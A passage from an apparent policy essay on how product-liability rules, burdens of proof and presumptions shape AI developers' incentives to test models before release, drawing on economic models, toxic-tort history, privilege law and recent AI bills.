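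Economists have also asked which side should bear the burden of proof. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, focus on the cost of producing evidence. Suppose that 40% of claims are sound, and that proving what happened would cost a victim $1 million in expert analysis but the developer only $200,000, because it has the files. If victims bear the burden, those with sound claims have to spend the money, an average of $400,000 over all claims. If the developer bears it, it spends money only to defeat unsound claims, an average of $120,000 over all claims. Giving the burden to the developer is cheaper here, and it helps victims whose sound claims are worth less than $1 million and who would otherwise not sue.

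*Acting with AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to logs of what an AI system did. It argues that if the developer or the business using the system controlled the logging, inadequate or selectively kept records should count as evidence of a design defect and can shift the burden to whoever could best have preserved them. This gives a developer a reason to build good logging before release. But these logs record how a system behaved in use, so a developer could keep excellent logs for a model it barely tested.

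Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, weigh the incentive to take care against the cost of lawsuits. In their model, a strong presumption for defendants prevents lawsuits but encourages carelessness, and a strong presumption for plaintiffs does the reverse. The best presumption depends on how much care matters, how much it costs to sue, and how much more easily a careful defendant can defend itself than a careless one. If an AI developer that tested well can't defend itself any better than one that didn't, a presumption for plaintiffs brings more lawsuits without rewarding the careful developer in court, and testing benefits the developer only by preventing injuries.

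### Repeated testing and repairs after release

The worked example has one test and one decision, but developers usually test a version, change the model and test again. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum 1992, published in 1995) models research in this way. Each round costs money and produces a design whose chance of injuring someone is random. The company sees how safe the design is and decides whether to sell it, try again or give up. If safety saves the company more in damages than it adds to production costs, the company sets a minimum level of safety and stops at the first design that meets it.

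Suppose each new version of a model costs 2 to build and test. Each version's chance of causing harm of 1,000 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10%, and safer versions cost no more to run. When q is 0.3, the developer should release the first version whose risk is below about 3.7%, which takes an average of 2.7 versions. When q is 0.7, the threshold falls to about 2.4%, and the average rises to 4.2 versions. In this setting, a presumption that raises q leads to more rounds of testing and a stricter standard for release.

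More testing can also lead to a less safe product. Daughety and Reinganum find that if a safer product costs more to make and the company pays for too little of the harm, the company keeps researching until it finds a design risky enough to be cheap. An AI developer might face this choice with a safeguard that checks every answer and so adds to the cost of every conversation. If q is low, the developer may use its tests to find out how much of the safeguard it can remove.

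Developers can also repair a model after release. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation*, describe 2012 work by the economists Chen and Hua, who modelled this option, as a study of how liability affects both safety investment before sale and remedies afterwards. Investment and remedies can substitute for each other. In the worked example, suppose that complaints reveal the flaw once 60 of the 100 in harm has occurred, and that spending 20 on a fix then prevents the remaining 40. When q is 0.3, the developer neither tests nor repairs. When q is 0.7, repair becomes worthwhile, and the expected cost of releasing first and repairing later is 6.2, compared with 6.1 for testing first.

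Under the presumption, testing still leaves the developer better off, but by 0.1 instead of 0.9, so a slightly more expensive test would no longer be worth running for the developer. Society's expected loss would be 8 with the later repair and only 7 with testing first. Liability is therefore likely to encourage pre-release testing less for a chatbot that its developer can update overnight than for a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

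Higher liability might also lead a developer to build a less ambitious product. In Lin and Zhang's model, more liability always makes the product safer, but it may also make it less novel if safety and novelty compete for the same research effort. For example, a developer could stop its chatbot from answering medical questions instead of testing the answers, which would reduce injuries but might also reduce testing.

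### Formal models of AI liability

Several recent models deal with AI directly. Most treat safety work as a single investment that makes a system more reliable, so their results apply to testing only to the extent that testing is part of that investment.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, consider a professional, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system that sometimes gives confident but false answers. The developer can invest in accuracy, including through tests on unseen data, but the doctor can't observe this investment. The doctor can check the answers at a cost, and catches some of the errors. If the developer is liable for harm to others, it has a reason to invest, but the doctor has less reason to check. If the doctor is liable, the reverse is true. In their model, making the developer liable is better unless the doctor's checks are critical,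 and checking becomes less important as the technology improves. A presumption against developers would probably also lead to more testing before release but less care in use.

Many AI products also involve a second company that builds on the developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a developer that sells access to its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies, which bear the losses when the model makes errors. The developer may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit of safety to its customers. Making the developer liable gives it a direct reason to invest, but also reduces its profits from the model and may lead it to charge higher fees. The paper's analysis covers ordinary errors that more safety training can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

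*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closest to modelling testing itself. In its model, a developer can release a system to a limited group, learn about its harms, and then decide whether to release it widely or withdraw it. The paper extends Shavell's result to AI by showing that the developer makes the right decisions about both testing and release if it has to pay for all the harm and shares society's beliefs about the risks.

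The result fails if the developer is too optimistic. In the worked example, suppose the developer believes the chance of a serious flaw is 4% when it is really 10%. Even if it were certain to lose in court (q = 1), it would expect to pay 4 whether or not it tested. At any lower estimate, no presumption could make the test worthwhile to the developer, because a presumption can't raise q above 1. The developer would then skip a test that might have corrected its estimate.

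Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial and use its results to decide on wider release. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) were more favourable to liability. They found that when testing is cheap, mandatory tests combined with liability come close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm.

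A limited release also exposes its users and others to the risks it is meant to measure. In the 2026 model, a developer that ignores harm to others runs such trials on too many people. Making it pay for that harm should lead it to run smaller trials, which could be an improvement. Red-teaming inside the company exposes far fewer people, so the usual concern about too little testing is more convincing there.

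The case for relying on damages is weaker for the largest risks. In a 2026 article in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua distinguish general risks from extreme ones, where the harm could be so large that full liability is impractical. They find that a well-designed liability rule can lead to the right balance of research into general risks but not into extreme risks, for which regulation can do better. A presumption might therefore give a developer good reason to test its chatbot's medical advice but too little reason to test whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon.

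## How liability can discourage developers from looking for risks

Testing can increase what a developer pays for the harm that remains, because it creates records that victims' lawyers can use to win more cases or larger awards. The calculations so far did not include this effect. A developer that expects to pay more if it tests may choose not to, which is called strategic ignorance. Legal scholars developed this argument about toxic chemicals, whose effects often appear decades after exposure.

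### The argument from toxic chemicals

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American tort law rewards chemical makers for not studying the long-term dangers of their products. Her argument starts with the burden of proof. A factory worker who develops leukaemia after handling a solvent for twenty years, for example, has to prove both that the solvent can cause leukaemia (general causation) and that it caused their own case (specific causation). *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases*, which defends the traditional rules against their critics, finds a broad consensus among American courts on what such plaintiffs must prove. Proving general causation requires scientific studies, and some courts insist on epidemiology, which compares disease rates in exposed and unexposed people.

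If nobody has done the studies, the worker loses the case. Wagner objects that courts rule this way without asking why the evidence is missing. Sometimes researchers cannot get it, because feeding people a suspected poison would be unethical. In other cases, it is missing only because nobody paid for an ordinary laboratory test.

The manufacturer is usually the only party that could have run the test cheaply. It knows what the product contains, which may be a trade secret, and it receives the complaints. Few victims have the money or time to do the testing themselves. In the mid-1990s, a cancer study of one chemical cost $2 million to $4 million, and the US government's own testing programme took six to eight years per substance.

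Most victims lack proof of causation, so a company that does not test has little to fear from them. If it tests and finds a danger, victims can use the results as that proof and as evidence that the company knew, which can bring punitive damages. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages over silicone breast implants. Dow Corning had put similar implants in four dogs, found signs of an immune reaction after two years, and eventually published the study without the bad results. The court also relied on evidence that the company knew it needed long-term studies. The award was for concealment rather than testing, but the company would have had no results to conceal if it had never run the dog study.

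The law professor Margaret Berger made a similar argument in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she explains why a company might rationally choose not to study its product's dangers or reveal them. Berger also stressed that most of the illnesses in these lawsuits have a background rate, meaning that people who were never exposed to the product get them too. One patient's medical history therefore cannot show what caused the illness.

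Wagner acknowledges that the argument may not hold for injuries that appear immediately, or for "signature" diseases so rare that doctors can trace them to one substance. Asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos, is the best-known example.

### What the testing gap proves

Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals then in commerce. It estimated that the share was only 38% for pesticide ingredients and 25% for drug ingredients, which companies generally had to test before selling them.

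These figures show that most chemicals went unstudied, at least in public, but not that liability was the reason. Drug makers faced lawsuits too, so the gap between 25% and 80% probably has more to do with regulation. Companies would also have had reasons not to test even if nobody could sue: tests cost money, customers could not tell a tested solvent from an untested one, competitors could use published results for free, and the managers responsible would have left their jobs before any cancers appeared. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) adds that environmental regulators tend to respond to news of a danger with fines and restrictions, which gives companies another reason to stay quiet. She had conceded in 1997 that nobody could prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards.

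Wagner also compared lawsuits and research for 43 chemicals. The number of published court opinions about a chemical correlated closely with the number of epidemiological studies of it (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This fits her claim that victims sue when studies exist. But lawsuits also prompt research, as they did with the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, and researchers at universities and research institutes wrote 95% of the epidemiological studies whose authorship she could check. The number of court opinions had no apparent relation to the number of long-term animal studies, which a manufacturer can run before anyone uses the product. This second comparison is more relevant to pre-deployment testing and does not support the theory, although Wagner thinks her data may be too rough to settle the matter.

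### When a company gains from not knowing

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, turned the argument into a model. A company sells a wrinkle cream containing nanoparticles that nobody has studied. Whether liability encourages the company to look for dangers depends on two variables:

- **The chance that someone traces injuries to the cream without the company's own research.** If this is close to zero, the company can expect to escape liability by doing nothing.
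- **How far liability depends on what the company actually knew.** At one extreme it pays only for dangers it knew about, and at the other it pays for all the harm, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Most American courts are somewhere in between and hold a company liable for dangers it should have known about.

Suppose the cream is harmful, and a nearly free study after launch would almost certainly reveal this. If the company runs the study, it withdraws the cream and owes $3 million to the people already injured. If it doesn't, the cream stays on sale until it becomes obsolete, and the potential liability grows to $400 million. But outsiders have only a 0.7% chance of linking the injuries to the cream, so the company expects to pay $2.8 million. Skipping the study therefore saves the company $200,000 on average, even though the study would almost certainly have prevented most of the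 harm.

A small change could reverse this result, since the study becomes worthwhile once the outsiders' chance passes 0.75%. Raising liability across the board would not have the same effect. If a new rule doubled both amounts, the company would compare $6 million with $5.6 million and still skip the study. A presumption therefore helps in Dana's example if it lets victims connect their injuries to the cream without the company's research, but not if it only makes cases easier to win once the connection is widely known.

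The results of tests before launch, by contrast, cannot add to a company's liability in this model. A company that finds a danger in time cancels the product, injures nobody and owes nothing. However, a low chance of detection makes such a test less worth paying for.

This is less reassuring for AI, because developers often add safeguards and release a model that still has known weaknesses. They also replace their models frequently, and a test of the new version may reveal a flaw in the old one, which people have been using for months. For those users, the result is much like Dana's study after launch.

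### The worked example with test records

In the earlier example, a presumption that gave victims a 70% chance of winning led the developer to test, because testing cost it $6.1 million and not testing cost $7 million. The $6.1 million consisted of $2 million for the test, an expected $2 million for the fix and $2.1 million in expected damages for the harm that remained.

Now suppose that test records double the damages for the remaining harm, because they show the jury that the developer knew about the flaw. Those damages rise from 2.1 to 4.2, which brings the total cost of testing to 8.2. Not testing still costs 7, so the developer does not test, even with the presumption in place.

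| Effect of test records on damages for the remaining harm | Testing pays if victims' chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| 25% higher | 0.64 |
| 50% higher | 0.73 |
| Doubled | Never |

If test records double the damages, testing costs as much as not testing even when victims are certain to win, so no presumption can make the test worthwhile. If victims have a 70% chance of winning, an increase in damages of about 43% is enough to cancel the benefit of testing. Records can also cancel that benefit without punitive damages. If they raise victims' chance of winning compensation for the remaining harm from 70% to 100%, testing costs 7, the same as not testing.

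Doubling is probably too pessimistic for this developer, which found the flaw and repaired most of it. A jury has more reason to punish a company that found a flaw and launched without fixing it. The example therefore applies best to flaws that the developer doubts it can fix or would be reluctant to delay a launch to fix. These may well include the most serious flaws.

### Which AI harms outsiders can trace

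Dana's first variable differs widely between the harms that AI systems can cause.

| Harm | What victims can get without the developer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice or encourages suicide | The conversation and medical records | How often the model does this, and what the developer knew |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Witnesses, a police report and the wreck | Sensor and software logs |
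| A hacker uses a model that runs on the developer's servers | Traces of the break-in | The hacker's exchanges with the model |
| A hacker uses a downloaded model | Traces of the break-in | Any record of which model the hacker used |
| Heavy use worsens many people's mental health | Individual histories and surveys of users | Proof of who would have been ill anyway |

The Florida pastor is in a much better position than the factory worker with leukaemia, because he has the conversation and does not need OpenAI's research to show what the chatbot told him. Outsiders can also test a chatbot far more cheaply than a chemical, for example by sending it thousands of questions about chest pain in an afternoon. A developer that does not look for failures that show up in ordinary conversation can expect a journalist, an academic or a plaintiff's expert to look for them instead, so not knowing about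 them gives it little protection.

Outside research has limits, though, because outsiders cannot see other users' conversations and may be unable to test a model that the developer has retired. Evaluators who want deeper access usually depend on the developer's goodwill. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, warns that companies, especially in biomedicine, have manipulated the scientific record about their own products. She argues that for some of them, this costs less than giving up a profitable but harmful activity.

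Gradual harms are the hardest to trace. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's heavy users would have become depressed without it, and that the chatbot raises this to 12%. Out of every twelve depressed users, two are ill because of the chatbot, but nobody can tell which two. Each of the twelve has a one-in-six chance of having been made ill by the chatbot, well short of the "more likely than not" that a court requires. *Performative Causation* (Smith-Drelich, 2020) describes this as a general problem, because epidemiology reveals much more about populations than about individuals. The EU's presumption for excessively difficult cases may not help these users either, since a claimant still has to show that the causal link is likely.

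In such a case, the developer's own research would not be enough for any single user to win a lawsuit, so fear of damages gives the developer little reason to avoid the research. The developer might still avoid it because of regulators or bad publicity. Damages become a strong deterrent when the research might show that the product more than doubles the risk, because the product then more likely than not caused each ill user's illness.

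### Hiding causation and hiding fault

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to the choice of how to release a model. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was involved. The need to prove causation therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. This example concerns logging more than testing, and publishing the weights even makes it easier for outsiders to test what the model can do.

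Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability strengthens the incentive to avoid looking for risks. Victims no longer have to prove carelessness, so evidence of causation is worth more to them and costs the developer more. Negligence partly offsets the incentive because a jury may find the riskier release unreasonable, but strict liability doesn't depend on whether the release was reasonable.

Ramakrishnan adds that negligence has another disadvantage compared with strict liability but doesn't specify it. Presumably, it is that negligence gives developers an incentive to hide fault. When a case depends on whether the developer was careless, documents that show what its staff knew, what they recommended and why management overruled them can hurt its defense. A developer might then run the tests but discourage staff from writing frankly about the results.

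Strict liability would only partly solve that problem, because in the United States evidence of recklessness would still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both, but Ramakrishnan considers this a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care. Most European countries do not award punitive damages, so test records should add less to what a developer pays there, although they can still help a claimant prove a defect.

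Ramakrishnan notes that bad test results can also harm a company's reputation and attract public scrutiny, so developers would have some reason to avoid them even if nobody could sue. He finds the problem especially troubling for frontier AI because society depends heavily on a few companies to discover the risks of their own technology.

### Reasons to test anyway

Test records can also prove that a developer took care. Suppose that good records cut the victims' chance of winning from 70% to 30% for the harm that remains after the fix. Testing then costs the developer 4.9, compared with 7 for not testing. AI developers seem to value this defence. Ramakrishnan found that developers replying to complaints about a model's dangerous behaviour each said they had taken reasonable precautions, and found no case in which one argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. In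 its answer to a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, OpenAI cited its pre-release testing related to users' mental health.

Wagner doubts that companies can count on this reward. If a jury decides that the testing was slightly inadequate, the company loses its defence and the victims can use the bad results against it. The defence also helps less where courts presume a defect instead of carelessness, as they do under the EU directive.

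A court can also treat a company that didn't test its product as if it had known of the risk. The 1998 Restatement charges a seller with knowledge of what reasonable testing would have revealed. In *Bichler v. Eli Lilly* (1982), a case about DES, a drug doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, a New York jury found that the manufacturers should have tested it on pregnant mice and that the tests would have revealed it could cause cancer. If courts doubled damages for a developer that should have known, as they do in the example for one that did know, not testing would cost 14, compared with 8.2 for testing. In practice, courts are more likely to use what a company should have known to establish liability than to increase damages.

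Proving what a missing test would have found is difficult. Geistfeld, whom Dana cites, calls the task "extraordinarily demanding" and thinks it effectively shields manufacturers from liability for many risks they could have discovered. It was easier for the DES jury because scientists had since linked the drug to cancer. It may also be easier for AI, because an expert can run the missing evaluation on a saved copy of the model in days, which is not possible with a twenty-year cancer study. The expert can do this only if the developer has kept the copy and the court orders access to it.

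Lawsuits can also expose a developer's decision not to look for risks. Jacob and Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence suits are good at producing information about companies' conduct, because the victim's lawyers have to investigate it. Ramakrishnan, who discusses their work, notes that several empirical studies found that the resulting damage to a company's reputation deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

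A company that avoids looking for risks usually leaves evidence that it did so. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons. It checked leftover tampons against its manufacturing specifications, but by the time of a trial over toxic shock syndrome, it had not studied whether tampon use was related to vaginal infection. All of this came out in the lawsuit. If an AI developer ignores complaints or turns down its staff's requests for more testing, a lawsuit could reveal that too.

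The same investigations also make bad test results more likely to surface, so they could lead developers to test either more or less. They are probably most effective at discouraging a developer from ignoring a danger that its staff have already noticed. They are less effective against dangers that nobody at the company has thought to look for. A presumption of carelessness would reduce some of this pressure on developers, but Ramakrishnan would accept that, partly because it seems wrong to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

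### Testing behind legal privilege

A developer that wants to know its risks without creating evidence can try to test through its lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps a client's confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of court. The work-product doctrine gives weaker protection to material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A law firm might hire the red-teamers, receive their findings and advise the developer on its legal exposure. If the court accepts this arrangement, the victims' lawyers do not get the red-teamers' findings.

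Courts do not always let companies keep test results confidential by involving lawyers. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a developer cannot hide a failed test by telling its lawyer about it. Courts also ask whether the company would have commissioned a similar report without the prospect of litigation. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach at the bank, even though the bank had arranged the work through a law firm. Pre-release evaluations look even more like ordinary business, because developers use them to decide whether to launch.

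A company that uses privilege to withhold bad test results generally cannot rely in court on its good results on the same subject. In the worked example, keeping the records out of court would bring the cost of testing down from 8.2 to 6.1, and the developer would again choose to test. But it would give up the chance to prove it had taken care, which could have cut the cost to 4.9. Privilege may therefore increase testing by some developers but reduce what the public learns.

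The safety benefit of testing depends on whether a company's lawyers let its engineers see the results. A lawyer for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, claimed that the manufacturer's legal team had kept its findings from company officials so that the officials could testify that they had no evidence of unusual harm. In 2006 a federal judge found that cigarette companies' lawyers had told scientists what research to do and had made baseless claims of privilege.

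Some American states protect companies' voluntary environmental audits from disclosure. Wagner lists state privilege laws among the legal protections that help companies conceal information. AI developers would find it harder to keep test results confidential in the many EU countries that do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, because they would have to commission the tests through an outside law firm.

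## Presumptions that depend on whether the developer tested

A presumption that applies to every developer raises what a company pays in liability whether or not it tests. A company may therefore still avoid testing because it fears its test records will be used against it. Lawmakers could instead apply the presumption only to developers that did not test or did not keep their results. Alternatively, they could leave the burden of proof on victims and give developers that tested a presumption of reasonable care or a safe harbour.

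The table compares these rules in the worked example (a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm, a $2 million test, and a $20 million repair that reduces the harm to $30 million). Costs are in millions of dollars. The last rule gives complete immunity to a developer that tests and repairs what it finds.

| Rule | Victims' chance of winning if the developer didn't test | Victims' chance if it did | Cost without testing | Cost with testing | Cost with testing if records double the damages |
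|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Presumption against every developer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Presumption only against untested developers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Immunity for tested developers | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the presumption applies only to developers who didn't test, testing is the better choice for a developer, at 4.9 versus 7 for not testing (lower is better). Testing is still better, at 5.8 versus 7, if test records double the damages. If the presumption applies to all developers, the same doubling means testing is no longer the better choice.

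Immunity is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to lose lawsuits. In this example, immunity on its own doesn't make testing worthwhile, because a developer that doesn't test expects to pay only 3, while the test and the expected repair cost 4. Testing would become worthwhile only if victims had more than a 40% chance of winning against a developer that hadn't tested.

Protecting developers that test also weakens their reason to act on the results. When victims have a 30% chance of winning, a developer that has found the flaw pays 29 if it repairs it and an average of 30 if it doesn't. If the victims' chance fell to 25%, the developer would leave the flaw in place. If immunity required only a test, the developer would pay 2 for the test, release the flawed model and owe nothing. A workable rule therefore has to deny protection to developers that ignore the flaws they find.

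### Presuming what a missing test would have shown

Courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proof onto a defendant whose failure left the victim without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had notified the hotel of its violations three times. Nobody could say how they had drowned. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its violations had not caused the deaths, partly because the hotel was so clearly at fault.

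Wagner proposed a general rule of this kind for toxic products in her 1997 article. If a manufacturer sold a product without a basic screening test, courts would presume that the product caused the victim's illness. The victim would have to show a normal or foreseeable exposure and a serious illness that the product might have caused. The manufacturer could still win by proving that the product was harmless, for example with tests it ran after the lawsuit began.

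If the manufacturer had run and published the basic test, the victim would have to prove causation in the usual way. If it had also run a full set of state-of-the-art tests, such as those regulators require for new drugs or pesticides, and found a low risk, nobody could sue it successfully even if later research proved the product harmful. The manufacturer would have to publish those results and prove that its tests met the standard. Wagner would also give companies five to ten years' notice to test products already on the market.

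Under the proposal, a manufacturer that runs a screening test escapes the presumption even if the result is worrying. Victims will rarely have the further studies they need to prove causation, so liability gives the manufacturer little reason to investigate further. Wagner concedes this but prefers a crude rule that companies can follow to a refined one that leads to years of litigation over how much testing was enough.

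*Pesticides, Children's Health Policy, and Common Law Tort Claims* (Klass, 2006) makes a narrower proposal that fits AI better. The victim would have to identify a specific test that the manufacturer could reasonably have run, and show that the manufacturer neither ran it nor produced similar data. The court would then presume that skipping the test was negligent, and that the results would have led a reasonable manufacturer to withdraw the product or choose a safer design.

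This would supply the link that the Florida pastor may struggle to prove. He would have to show, with an expert's help, that tests of medical advice on urgent symptoms were available and that OpenAI had not run them. OpenAI would then have to prove that the tests would have made no difference.

Klass prefers this to broader proposals that would shift the burden whenever someone was exposed to an inadequately tested chemical, because those depart much further from existing law. The main weakness of the narrower version is that after an injury, an expert can often think of a test that would have caught the problem, and a developer cannot run every test that someone might later name. Courts would have to insist that the test was a reasonable choice before release.

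### Existing rules in Germany and California

German courts already reverse the burden of proof against some companies that fail to check their products. In 1990 a nine-year-old girl lost part of the sight in one eye when a bottle of mineral water exploded. At the time, she could claim for pain and suffering only if the bottling company was at fault, and she normally had to prove that the defect arose before the bottle left the company's control. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1995) confirmed that the company must instead prove the defect arose later if it breached its duty to inspect the bottles before release (*Befundsicherungspflicht*).

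In these cases, the word means a duty to check the condition of each bottle a company refills and remove any that look dangerous. The word suggests a duty to preserve findings, and some commentators have read it as a duty to keep records. The actual duty is more demanding, and good records do not help a company whose checks were poor.

The BGH asked whether a pressure test at 5 bar was strong enough, given that companies tested thinner bottles at 5.5 to 6 bar. It also doubted that inspectors who had to look at four bottles a second could spot a chip a few millimetres wide. The checks had to reduce the risk of explosions significantly, but they did not have to prevent every one. The court sent this part of the case back for more evidence.

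According to Lenz and Bertram, in *Product liability*, the court confirmed its general rules of proof in August 2023, when it rejected a claim over a broken hip implant. For AI, the presumption about bottles would be most useful when someone else has retrained a downloaded model and the developer says that the dangerous behaviour appeared only then. A developer with good tests of the original model could prove that. If the model runs unchanged on the developer's own servers, nobody is likely to dispute where the flaw came from.

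California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Private citizens can sue over a missing warning even if nobody is ill, and penalties reach $2,500 a day. A business doesn't have to warn if it proves that the exposure is low enough, which for cancer means that a lifetime of exposure at that level poses no significant risk.

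This gave companies a reason to want official safety thresholds and to supply the data regulators needed to set them. Klass reports that California set nearly 300 thresholds without a legal challenge, and quotes a review panel that called this "100 years of progress" by federal standards. The law also led some manufacturers to reduce the lead in their products.

These results support the idea that shifting the burden can make companies produce safety data. They are weaker evidence on whether it makes companies look for unknown dangers, because the law covers only chemicals already known to be harmful. A company that tests an unlisted chemical may give the state grounds to list it, and one that uses a listed chemical can post a warning instead of doing research.

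*Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposes a rule that would also cover untested chemicals. Failing to test a chemical would itself be a public nuisance (a wrong against the community), and courts could order the tests before anyone had proved an injury. Lin, a law professor, suggests this partly because a law requiring comprehensive testing would meet strong political resistance.

### A model bill for frontier AI

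In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a draft law for American states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's pre-deployment testing was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Among other things, it would look at whether:

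- the red-teamers had enough expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures
- the developer tested its controls in realistic conditions and not just in a laboratory
- it tested again after a major change to the model
- it recorded its methods, its results and any decision to release the model despite a known risk.

The model bill would require developers to keep records of their testing and safeguards for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference on any factor to which they were relevant. The EU presumption against defendants that refuse to disclose evidence is narrower because it applies only to evidence they have. The model bill's inference could also apply to a developer that never tested or that deleted its results, since it would be unable to produce the required records.

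The court could decline to draw the adverse inference, and even if it inferred that the testing was poor, the victim would still have to prove a defect and causation. In the worked example, the bill would therefore raise victims' chance of winning against a developer that had not tested, but by an uncertain amount.

Developers also cannot be sure that good testing would protect them from liability. Under the bill, complying with regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim, and following the state of the art would not protect a developer whose practices still fell short. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers should bear the burden because they have almost exclusive access to evaluation results and design decisions. A developer might reply that it would have to write down its doubts about a model without knowing whether doing so would help it in court.

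The bill would also apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, however old the model is. Since it would take effect 90 days after enactment, a developer could face an inference because it lacks records about an old model that it never thought to keep. Wagner's five-year notice period avoids this problem, but it is very long for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

### Protection for developers that test

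Dana proposes reducing liability for companies that volunteer to test nanotechnology products before and after launch. In the wrinkle-cream example, skipping the study saved the company only $200,000. If the government paid a tenth of the $3 million the company would owe after a study, running the study would be cheaper than skipping it. The company would then withdraw the cream and prevent most of the harm.

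This relief is modeled on federal preemption, which blocks many state lawsuits over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. Dana would limit the relief more tightly than preemption. Companies would lose protection if they knew of a danger and failed to act, or misled regulators. Government officials would supervise the testing, and the main results would be public.

Dana thinks that companies would enrol the products they worry about most, since those carry the greatest potential liability. Regulators could then see which products to examine. But companies might also wait for others to do the research. If two manufacturers sell sunscreens with the same nanomaterial, a study of either product may reveal the danger of both, so each has a reason to let the other pay. Dana would offer more generous relief to the first companies that join. AI developers could also be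 tempted to wait, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes two possible bargains over AI liability. In the first, developers accept a central regulator, public or private, in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the second, developers that follow industry best practice get a safe harbour, while others may still sell their products but face lawsuits without that protection. Ball favours some compromise of this kind because he expects courts to expand AI liability anyway and fears that this would slow innovation. He warns that regulators can serve political or business interests, and that courts tend to erode legal limits on liability over time.

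American lawmakers have tried several versions:

- **California's SB 813**, a 2025 bill, proposed private organisations that would certify AI models. Early versions gave developers of certified models extra protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year.
- **Colorado's AI Act**, as the legislature passed it in 2024, presumed that developers had used reasonable care if they met its documentation and disclosure duties. It concerned discrimination by high-risk systems, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so the presumption did not protect developers from injured people. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes.
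- **Texas's AI law**, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. This directly reduces the danger of looking for problems. But again only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence has no effect on what a company owes to victims.
- **The federal RISE Act**, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed to protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish technical documentation. It would reward disclosure more than testing.

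The laws in Colorado and Texas therefore do little to offset developers' fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will use bad test results against them. SB 813 would have done more, but its effect would have depended on how demanding the certifiers were.

### Extra damages for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests leaving the burden of proof unchanged and increasing what some developers pay when they lose. A developer would owe damages on top of compensation if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look periodically for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could have to pay personally for failing to hire such outsiders.

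Without a presumption, testing in the worked example would become cheaper than not testing if developers who didn't test paid about two-thirds more in damages. If test records doubled the damages for the remaining harm, the damages for developers who didn't test would also have to nearly double.

An advantage of this approach is that the victim would have to prove only that the developer failed to investigate, not what the investigation would have found. But the victim must first win the underlying case. If victims had only a 5% chance of winning, even a developer that found the flaw would rather risk $5 million in expected damages than spend $20 million on the repair. Extra damages are therefore better suited to harms that victims can trace, such as those from a chatbot's dangerous advice, while a presumption of causation is more effective for harms that are hard to trace.

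Ramakrishnan thinks these measures are worth considering but doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove a developer's reasons to avoid looking for risks. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks and must empower independent parties to check that they do.

### Testing only to qualify

Any rule that rewards testing gives companies a reason to run the cheapest test that counts. Suppose the developer in the worked example could also run a token test, which costs $100,000 and finds nothing, or the quick test from earlier, which costs $500,000 and finds the flaw half the time. The table shows the developer's total costs, in millions of dollars, under a presumption against developers that did not test.

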